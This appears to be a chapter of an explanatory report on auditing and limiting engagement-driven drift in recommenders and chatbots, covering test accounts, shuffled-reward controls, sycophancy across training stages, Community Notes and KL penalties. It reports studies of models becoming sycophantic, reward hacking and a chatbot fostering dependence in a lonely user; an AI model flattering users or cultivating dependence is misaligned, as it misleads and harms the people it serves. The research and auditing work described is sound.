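Regulators, journalists and academics usually can't see a platform's reward, logs or holdout, but they can create test accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what the system shows them. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers set up 25 accounts and gave each a political leaning by having it watch videos that matched that leaning. They then checked about 60 recommended videos per account to confirm that TikTok had picked up the leaning, and excluded accounts that failed even after retraining. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers used a language model to choose each account's reaction to a video, based on details such as its description and transcript. This makes it easier to run many accounts by the same rules.

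An auditor can't tell from a single account whether the platform is drifting, because the account's feed changes anyway as the recommender learns its tastes. An auditor could create a new group of accounts every few months, have every account follow the same script, and compare the groups' feeds at the same account age. If accounts created in July reached more extreme material after two weeks than those created in January, the recommender or the supply of posts had changed. Auditors also need to save posts when they see them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that some posts its test accounts had seen were unavailable through the platforms' official data services months later.

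Test accounts need only public access, but they show how the system treats invented users, who may not resemble real ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that auditors struggle to build representative samples, and that platforms' own experiments give stronger evidence but are rare. An auditor who starts after launch also has no baseline from before the system began learning.

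*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT over more than 1,000 conversation turns and found that it behaved differently in the chat app than through the developer interface. The study also tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the developer interface, two months apart and under the same model name. According to Kaplan, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Auditors should therefore test the app that people use, record the date of every conversation, and repeat the test even if the model's name stays the same.

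## Testing whether the reward caused the drift

An operator who gets an alarm knows that outputs have changed, but not why. The audience reward is only one possible cause, since Andon Labs' radio stations changed a great deal during months when they had almost no listeners. The operator needs a different reward if the current one favours hostile posts, but a new reward will change little if users have begun to ask angrier questions or an engineer has added a careless line to the prompt.

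### Separating the users from the system

To separate changes in the model from changes in what users ask, the operator has the launch model and the current model each answer a sample of prompts from launch and a sample from this month. Suppose the four sets of answers have these invented average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Launch prompts | Current prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch model | 0.40 | 0.45 |
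| Current model | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Extremity has risen by 0.15 in all. On the launch prompts, replacing the old model with the new one adds 0.06. With the old model, replacing the old prompts with the new ones adds 0.05. The remaining 0.04 appears only when both change:

0.55 − 0.46 − 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.04.

The new model therefore responds more strongly than the old one to the kind of prompt users now send. This could happen if more users want reassurance and training has made the model more likely to give it.

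The operator needs that last figure to decide whether to restore the launch model. The restored model would answer today's prompts, so the average would fall from 0.55 to 0.45, an improvement of 0.10. Testing on launch prompts alone would give an improvement of only 0.06.

The 0.04 is also the least certain of the three figures, because it combines the errors of four averages. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.01, the 0.04 has a standard error of 0.02 and is only just distinguishable from zero. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this error, because a provocative prompt tends to raise both models' scores and the subtraction cancels much of the increase.

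Everything else around the prompt has to stay the same, including instructions and stored memory. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so extra text alone was not the cause. A company that adds a memory feature could therefore see flattery rise without any change in the model or the reward.

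The reward may also be responsible for the share of the drift that comes from prompts, because the system's earlier outputs may have changed what its users ask for. Comparing these users with the holdout group, who stayed on the launch version, can help test this. If both groups send angrier prompts, events in the news are a likelier explanation. If only users of the updated system do, that system has probably changed them. New users attracted by the service's reputation will join both groups, so this comparison won't detect a change in who signs up.

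### Varying the weight on the reward

The model's own contribution to the drift could have several causes, because engineers may have changed the training data and the underlying model since launch, as well as the reward. To isolate the reward's effect, the operator can train several copies from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, and change only the weight on the audience reward. Han and colleagues did this with three weights on predicted hearts. If the copy with zero weight drifts as far as the others, something other than the reward caused the drift.

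Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the results should look like. They write β for optimization pressure, which is how hard training pushes toward high reward relative to the penalty for leaving the starting model. When β is small, the covariance rule from the reweighting model holds, so doubling the weight should roughly double the drift. At higher pressure, this proportionality breaks down and the direction can even reverse. If a share *p* of the starting model's answers are flattering, the share after training is

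*p* *m*₁ / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀),

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the flattering answers and *m*₀ is the average over the rest. The exponential gives great weight to a few answers with very high rewards.

Suppose that 20 percent of answers are flattering. Nine in ten flattering answers earn a reward of 0 and one in ten earns 3, while every other answer earns 1. The share of flattering answers falls to 17 percent when the reward's weight, β, is 0.5, but rises to 21 percent at β = 1 and 58 percent at β = 2. An operator who tried only the lowest weight would conclude that the reward discourages flattery. Testing several weights, including one higher than the service will use, is safer.

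A version of this test uses less compute because it requires no training. The launch model writes several answers to each prompt, the operator keeps the one with the highest reward, and a judge checks whether the chosen answers become more extreme as the number of candidates grows. Shapira and colleagues tested their theory this way on questions in which the user leaned toward a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. An overall average would have combined these opposite effects, so the operator should report results by type of prompt. The test can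 miss behaviour that the launch model almost never produces but that repeated training could build up.

Reversing the reward gives stronger evidence than removing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with 20 pairs of grading rules, in which one set emphasized a value such as supportiveness and the other its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent under the first kind of rules, 36.9 percent under the second, and 37.9 percent under a neutral judge. The gap between the two kinds of rules grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, and the first kind produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs. The effect is modest, even for values chosen to produce it, but a gap that follows the reward and widens with training is hard to attribute to anything else.

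### Training on meaningless feedback

Training can change a model even when the feedback carries no information. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math, which already leans strongly toward mathematics, gets better test scores after training on random rewards, while OLMo 3 does not. The suggested explanation is that, on a narrow set of prompts, random rewards can reinforce the answers a model already favours. A chatbot with a mild habit of flattery might become more flattering if it were retrained on its own answers, whatever its users thought of them.

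To measure this effect, the operator trains a twin model on the same prompts with the rewards shuffled among the answers. If users chose between two answers, a coin toss picks the winner instead. If a reward model supplies the scores, shuffling those scores is better than training a new reward model on shuffled hearts, because the new model might learn an accidental pattern and push the twin steadily in one direction. Neither El and Zou's main experiments nor Scott and Roberts' study included such a twin.

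A slightly different test is to train a twin with constant rewards, which shows what the rest of the training does. This works with the many training methods that compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, because equal rewards cancel out and the model learns nothing from them. Under rejection fine-tuning, the equivalent is to train the twin to imitate randomly chosen messages instead of the winning ones.

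A control of this kind holds the rewards constant but not the answers the model practises, as Schulz (2026) shows in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. The experiment used pairs of copies of a small Qwen model, a design taken from animal learning. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward when it gave a particular sequence of two answers in a simple game. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The first copies soon gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and their twins in only 634. A second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. An operator usually wants to measure the total effect of the reward, including the effect of practising the answers it favours, so shuffling is enough.

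In both experiments, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers later learned a new task faster. Two models that look equally extreme may therefore drift at different speeds under a new reward, although results from a two-button game may not apply to chatbots.

One shuffled run is not enough, because random feedback may push each run a different way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained OLMo-2 on random rewards, used 16 or 32 runs for each type of training prompt. If the reward has no effect, a single real run will still come out more extreme than a single shuffled run half the time. The chance that all of five real runs will come out more extreme than all of five shuffled ones is only 1 in 252. Han and colleagues needed 256 high-end processors for one to two days per run, so ten runs at that scale would take at least 61,000 processor-hours. A smaller model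 needs less computing but may drift differently.

### Measuring each stage: the case of sycophancy

Before any user reacts to a chatbot, engineers have usually pretrained it on general text, then trained it on example answers (instruction tuning), then on preferences, and sometimes also on tasks with checkable solutions. If they save the model after each stage and give every version the same tests, they can see which stage a trait first appeared in.

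Researchers have tested whether the reward caused the drift most thoroughly for sycophancy, which is commonly blamed on preference training. That account goes back largely to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They analysed 15,000 human choices between answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But they concluded only that human preferences were likely part of the cause. When they selected answers more strongly with the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

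*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested the common account in three open model families. It used SycEval to measure giving way to objections, ELEPHANT to measure social validation, and an opinion test to measure how often a model sides with the user's stated views. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
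|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
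| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the instruction-tuned model already scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, three of them for OLMo 3, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points on the opinion test. It came after OLMo 3's preference training, in a stage that rewards checkable answers.

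The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50 on the opinion test, not zero. Preference training added 7.2 of the 19.9 points Tülu 3 gained since pretraining, which is more than a third. Other models that had already been through preference training also wrote much of the instruction data, so human approval may have had an effect during instruction tuning, before the preference training stage.

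### Two behaviours with different origins

A change in how often a model switches answers can also mislead. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's lead, which is the log probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduces the lead. The suggested answer can overtake the model's own only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If training raises the lead from 1 to 4 and the push from 2 to 3, a model that used to switch will now keep its answer, even though the user's suggestion influences it more than before.

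Using these measures, Yao and colleagues found that when the claim came before the question, every pretrained model already deferred to it, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept that ranking.

The tendency to give way in conversation developed differently during training. The three pretrained models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version except one released model gave way more often, including on the questions where it had been most certain. In Tülu 3 the tendency was strongest after instruction tuning and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

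The pretrained models' high SycEval scores don't necessarily contradict this, because SycEval's users escalate from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, while this objection included no reasons.

Preference training can nevertheless have a large effect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 gave in to pushback on 12 percent of questions after instruction tuning and 32 percent after preference training. In much of the preference data, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a small one had written the rejected answer. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent. Swapping the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred reduced the rate to 0.6 percent.

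Unlike measuring stages, the swap isolates the cause. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way, and the trained model picked up that difference. Yet the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. An operator therefore can't conclude that training on highly rated answers is safe just because they read them and found no flattery.

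Blank and colleagues also found, as the other two studies did, that Tülu 3's original preference training slightly reduced how often the model backed down. When they replaced its preference pairs with ones written by the same two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Models pick up some deference from pretraining, and instruction tuning often adds the habit of backing down. Preference training then strengthens or weakens that habit, depending on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

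Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in three public datasets. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. Human preferences therefore contain some pressure toward agreement, but much of it rewards appropriate agreement.

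A model's average rate of yielding to users can also stay level while the questions it yields on change. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 saved versions. The level of yielding was usually already there before instruction tuning, but for most models the later stages determined which questions they yielded on. In one test, somebody had put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent, while for Meta's own model, built from the same pretrained Llama, it rose only from 49 to 60 percent. An operator should therefore compare stages question by question as well as on average. Huang and Cai caution that data, objectives and training time change together between stages, so their method can show where a change occurred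 but not what caused it.

### Testing the loop itself

These pipelines used curated preference data, much of it written or judged by models, rather than live reactions from their own users. The studies therefore don't test the feedback loop in which an audience's reactions to a model shape its next update. A high score after instruction tuning is a starting level that an audience reward could still raise.

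Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets, of which Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, offers the nearest evidence of what live users might reward. When a user made an invalid moral claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which used annotators recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, the more agreeable answer to such claims lost slightly more often than it won. The researchers did not train a model on either set of votes, but the contrast suggests that results from curated data may understate how much an audience would reward agreement.

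To test the loop, an operator can treat each audience-driven update as another training stage, and save and score the model before and after it. The shuffled twin also has to go through every round, with its own random group of users, whose reactions the operator collects and shuffles before each update. If the operator reused reactions to the main system, the twin would be trained on reactions to answers it never gave.

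## Choosing a reward that does not pay for extremity

If tests show that the audience reward causes the drift, the operator can change what the reward counts. In an invented example of how large that change may need to be, a feed shows each of two posts to the same number of people and asks some of them whether the post was worthwhile.

| | Likes | Comments | Share who call it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
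| Moderate post | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Extreme post | 8 | 9 | 35% |

If a comment counts as much as five likes, the moderate post scores 20 and the extreme one 53. Suppose the operator adds the survey share, multiplied by a weight *w*. The moderate post then ranks higher only if

20 + 0.60*w* > 53 + 0.35*w*,

which requires a weight above 132. With a weight of 20, the scores are 32 and 60. The company could announce that its ranking now includes survey answers, yet these two posts would appear in the same order as before. In a system that learns from the score, the gap between the posts would shrink from 33 to 28, so drift would slow by about 15 percent and continue in the same direction.

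The weight on comments matters just as much. With a survey weight of 20, the moderate post ranks higher once a comment counts for less than one like. In 2021, Facebook removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. This example comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which collects the experience of seven large platforms from a one-day workshop.

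### Surveys and quality scores

Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts or videos. Platforms usually survey a random sample, so the answers don't come mainly from the small group of users who like and comment most. But few people answer, so the platform has to train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A predictor that weak will score most posts near the average. If it put the two invented posts at 50 and 45 percent, the survey term would need a weight above 660.

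Survey wording also changes the answers. Workshop participants had often found that asking whether a post made the user angry gave significantly different results from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that such surveys help retention, but Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has since reported that a survey-trained model raised engagement, retention and satisfaction in the company's short-video feed. According to Social Media Today, Meta says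 the match between its recommendations and users' true interests rose from 48.3 percent to over 70 percent.

Those gains don't show that the feed became less extreme. Meta asked users, "How well does this video match your interests?", as quoted in PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Someone with extreme views could honestly give a hostile video the top score. Asking people what they want to see has a similar limit, since ranking tweets by users' stated wishes left attacks on the other side about as common as before. For a chatbot, a survey right after the conversation may reward flattery just as a heart does. Asking a week later whether the advice was any good would give users time to find out, but fewer would reply.

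A quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a classifier or a simple rule, so readers who reward extreme posts can't raise it directly. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. Facebook's two-year test without some quality terms showed the reverse, an early gain followed by a loss. Facebook's usual ranking includes quality terms, which may also explain why its chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources in 2020.

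The drawback is that somebody has to define quality, and a classifier may measure something else. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a field test of alternative feeds, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly measured comment length. Training a language model on that score would probably have taught it to write long comments.

### Approval across divides

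*Bridging-based ranking* gives an item a high score when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The simplest version, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), ranks each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose 95 percent of left-leaning readers and 45 percent of right-leaning readers like one post, while 65 and 60 percent like another. The first post has the higher average, 70 percent against 62.5, but it ranks lower because its lowest approval rate is 45 percent and the second post's is 60. To show how bridging differs from engagement ranking, *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gives an example of a feed in which the most divisive post comes last.

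The best-known deployed case is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows the ones that pass a threshold. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method when the company was still Twitter. A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and the model predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

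μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single axis. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint, and X shows a note only if *i*ₙ reaches 0.40. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each *i* and 0.03 times the square of each *f*. Because the penalty on *i* is five times as heavy, the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can.

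For example, suppose μ is 0.3, every rater has average leniency (*i*ᵤ = 0) and a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and there are enough ratings for a nearly exact fit.

| Who rated the note helpful | Helpfulness *i*ₙ | Viewpoint *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on both sides | 0.70 | 0 |
| Everyone on one side, nobody on the other | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Everyone on one side, with no ratings from the other | 0.12 | 0.58 |

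X would show only the note that both sides found helpful. A note with unanimous support from one side scores just 0.12, no matter how many people on that side rate it.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users outside the programme. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen because at least 84 percent of raters found them helpful, the figure was 22 percent. In a later survey, the figure for the bridging method was 26 percent, so its advantage may be smaller than the first comparison suggests.

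*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that with this method X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. The penalty on *i*ₙ works like nine extra ratings of zero. A note with nine ratings therefore needs an average of 0.80, after adjustment for leniency and viewpoint, to reach the threshold, while a note with fifty needs 0.47. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in a reconstruction of X's main model. A third of them would have qualified if they had received enough further ratings like the ones they already had.

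Coverage has also been falling. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found high turnover among note writers. During the 2026 midterm campaign, 93.1 percent of the false election claims that the monitoring company NewsGuard checked had no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

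Raters can also block notes on purpose. When Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, it stopped publishing helpful notes once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked them down. Real raters may behave differently, and X has since added defences, following a study of coordinated manipulation it conducted with Stanford University, *Gaming Consensus* (2026).

The single axis is a more basic limit for an operator worried about drift. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses only one viewpoint dimension to avoid overfitting. Bridging removes the reward for extremity only on the axis it measures, so a post attacking a third group could score very well if left and right share a prejudice against that group.

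The evidence from Community Notes is also about choosing notes, not ranking a feed. In 2025 X began a pilot to identify posts liked by people with different perspectives (Axios, *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on*, 2025). X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach, according to Social Media Today. A feed can't wait 26 hours for ratings, so an operator would have to predict each side's approval, which carries the same risk of error as predicting survey answers.

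### Rewarding return visits

Another option is to reward an outcome that comes after the click. In 2012, YouTube began optimizing for watch time as well as clicks. According to the company, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

Retention is a noisy reward. A user may see 3,000 posts in a month and then either come back or not, and that one outcome is weak evidence about any single post. Platforms therefore look for everyday actions that predict retention. Participants in the 2024 workshop thought that high-effort actions, such as long comments and reposts with added text, were the most valuable. An operator who chose weights this way could end up giving comments a high weight, which put the extreme post ahead in the invented example.

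Retention can also reward dependence. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may visit less often if it encourages him to join a club, and more often if it tells him that nobody else understands him. Those extra visits will look like satisfaction in the company's records. The long-horizon recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated had a similar flaw, since it raised engagement by changing what its users wanted. An operator who rewards retention should also ask users whether they wish they spent less time on the service, and check whether any gain comes mainly from a few heavy users.

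### Capping strong reactions

A cap limits how much one person can add to a score. Suppose three people wrote all nine comments on the extreme post while arguing with each other, and two people wrote one comment each on the moderate post. If the score counts only one comment per person, the extreme post scores 23 and the moderate one still scores 20. Any survey weight above 12 now puts the moderate post first.

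The operator can instead replace the number of comments with log₂(1 + comments), so that each additional comment adds less. One comment still counts as five likes, but three comments count as ten and seven count as fifteen. The posts then score 17.9 and 24.6, and the survey weight has to exceed 27.

Shrinking the bonus does little to limit the influence of people who react more often. In the news-ranking experiment, cutting the bonus from 100 points to 10 would still have left most of the extra weight on extreme readers' clicks. The bonus would have to be below 0.9 points, less than the click itself earns, to reduce that extra weight to 10 percent. Dividing each reaction by that user's usual reaction rate would remove the difference. Some platforms already cap or normalize signals such as blocks and reports because people use them strategically to push down posts they oppose.

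Laprevotte's proposed rule for Community Notes caps the weight of any single rating. Two strong ratings could still outweigh five moderate ones, so the rule also compares the number of raters on each side with the numbers for notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule would have published 75.4 percent of the notes X had published and 35,945 others. People rated these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X had published. The rule changed several things at once, so the result can't show how much the cap contributed.

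A cap on the reward discards information, because a post that helped someone through a crisis counts the same as one that was mildly amusing. It also leaves the reward unchanged below the cap, so if posts stop earning more once their hostility passes 4 on the ten-point scale, a system that starts at 2 can still drift toward 4.

### Field tests of alternative feeds

Stray and colleagues ran the largest independent comparison. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension randomly assigned 9,386 people to see either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives on the desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit. The table shows the effects on partisan hostility and people's reported experience in standard deviations, and on daily use in minutes. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

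| Change to the feed | Party hostility | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Raise constructive posts only | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Add posts that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add news from credible outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
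| Replace political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

People used Facebook for about 5.5 minutes a day on these computers, X for 3 and Reddit for 1.8. Relative to those averages, ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower cut Facebook use by about 7 percent and increased X use by 16 percent. By comparison, switching to a nearly chronological feed in 2020 reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, states that the reason X differed from the other two platforms is unknown.

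The separate usage results for the five alternatives are a safer guide than the published combined figures, which may not describe all five. The combined figure for X is a rise of 0.32 minutes a day, but the simple average of the five separate estimates is 0.13. On all three platforms, the combined figures are almost identical to those for the two feeds that raised constructive posts.

Across all five alternatives, party hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. People rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale, and this gap narrowed by 1.5 points. Reported experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, with stronger statistical evidence than for the fall in hostility. The hostility result would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the study's ten preregistered main outcomes.

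The most direct use of bridging was a feed that replaced political posts with ones a language model predicted both parties would value. It had the smallest estimated effect on hostility of the five alternatives and reduced X use by 17 percent, though the study was too small to rank the alternatives reliably. The weak effect on hostility may reflect poor predictions rather than a flaw in bridging.

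These tests measured how a different feed affects its readers. The platforms' own recommenders were still learning from engagement, and creators had no new reason to change what they posted. The tests therefore can't show whether a system trained on one of these scores would stop drifting. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, and some team members are building feeds for the social network Bluesky.

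### Whose choice counts, and who pays

An operator can seem paternalistic when it ranks an angry post lower because of a survey or a classifier, even though people chose to click on it. Stray and colleagues accept that designing feeds to change political attitudes raises serious ethical questions, and say they wanted to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it.

The usual reply is that what people click on differs from what they say they want. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. In a 2020 analysis by Facebook, users called the most widely seen posts "bad for the world" more often than they did average posts. Facebook, not its users, also chose to count a comment as much as five likes, so ranking by engagement involves the operator's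 judgement too.

This reply justifies surveys better than it justifies some alternative feeds. A survey uses people's own opinions, even if some give the answer that sounds respectable. But people reported worse experiences with two of the five feeds that Stray and colleagues tested, so an operator can't defend those two as what users say they want. The operator has to defend them by their benefits to other people, such as less hostile politics, and should say so openly.

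Letting users choose would avoid part of the problem. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds whose weights come from each user's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about personal values. But on most platforms only a few percent of users ever use the ranking controls, so most people will get whatever default the operator chooses. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from an internal Meta document in which 0.72 percent of people hid their like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35 percent kept them hidden when that was the default.

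If people spend less time on a service that sells advertising, its owners lose revenue first. Creators who depended on the old ranking may also lose income, and the company may pass some of the cost on to users by charging fees or offering fewer free features. Many people who benefit from less hostile politics don't use the service, so the company has little commercial reason to accept a lasting loss for their sake, especially if a competitor keeps the old reward.

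Some losses are temporary, and these mainly hurt the team that makes the change. Companies typically decide whether to release a feature after a one- or two-week test. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos still looked like a loss after three weeks, so a team judged on a two-week test would probably have abandoned the change.

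## Limiting how far updates can move the system

Even a carefully chosen reward may favour extreme outputs without anyone noticing. An operator can therefore also limit how far updates move the system, whatever the reward favours. Most of these limits reduce the reward the system earns, and all of them leave something unbounded.

### The choice of reference model

The most common limit is the KL penalty used in RLHF. Training maximizes

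average reward − κ × KL divergence from the reference model,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The best model by this measure multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/κ), then rescales. This is the update in the reweighting model, with *b* = 1/κ.

Suppose extremity follows a bell curve with variance 1, and reward rises by 1 for each unit of extremity. With κ = 5, training moves the mean by 0.2. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so this update produces a divergence of 0.02 nats.

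If the operator now makes the updated model the new reference and trains again, the mean moves by another 0.2, and the divergence from the new reference is again 0.02 nats. After ten updates the mean has moved by 2. The ten measured divergences add up to only 0.2 nats, but the divergence from the original model is 2²/2, or 2.0 nats. If the original model had stayed the reference, the tenth run would have ended where the first did, 0.2 from launch. Keeping the reference fixed gives up 1.8 units of audience reward in this example, so operators may be tempted to move it.

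Penalizing divergence from a fixed reference discourages movement but doesn't cap it. If the audience's taste for extremity doubled, the mean would move by 0.4 and the divergence would reach 0.08 nats. For a firmer limit, the operator can raise κ whenever the divergence exceeds a target.

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from a reference model, so an auditor should ask which reference a company uses. According to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), it may be the previous version, the initial fine-tuned model or something else. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot, because the penalty had grown until it left little room for further learning. Such replacements are easier to defend for reasoning tasks with checkable answers than for an audience reward, where each one lets the model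 drift further in the same direction. For image generators, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) recommends adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, because that drift makes reward hacking more likely. A large penalty of this kind slows learning.

Some training algorithms limit only how fast the model changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO, a widely used algorithm, has a built-in penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model. In their experiments without a further penalty, divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it does in the example.

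An operator who retrains in rounds can also restart each round from the launch model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Restarting gave the most reliable results but limited how much later rounds could gain. When each round continued from the last model, divergence built up, and the model did not recover from over-optimization in the second round. Training each new reward model on the preferences from every round so far also helped.

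The simulated judges in that study were right by definition, so more data brought the reward model closer to the truth. If real users prefer flattery, more data will only make the reward model better at predicting that preference. Restarting would still limit how far the system can move from its launch version.

### What a small divergence can hide

KL divergence is an average, so a large change in rare outputs may hardly affect it. If training raises the probability of some kind of output from *q* to *p*, the divergence is at least

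*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

An update can increase dangerous advice tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent of answers, with a KL divergence of as little as 0.014 nats, less than that of the first small update in the example.

Averaging over users hides even more. In the earlier case, harmful answers to the most vulnerable 2 percent of users rose from 0.5 to 30 percent. The formula gives a divergence of 0.98 nats for those users, but only 0.02 across all users. The operator should therefore calculate the divergence separately for different kinds of conversation and limit the largest figure, although this works only for groups that someone has thought to separate.

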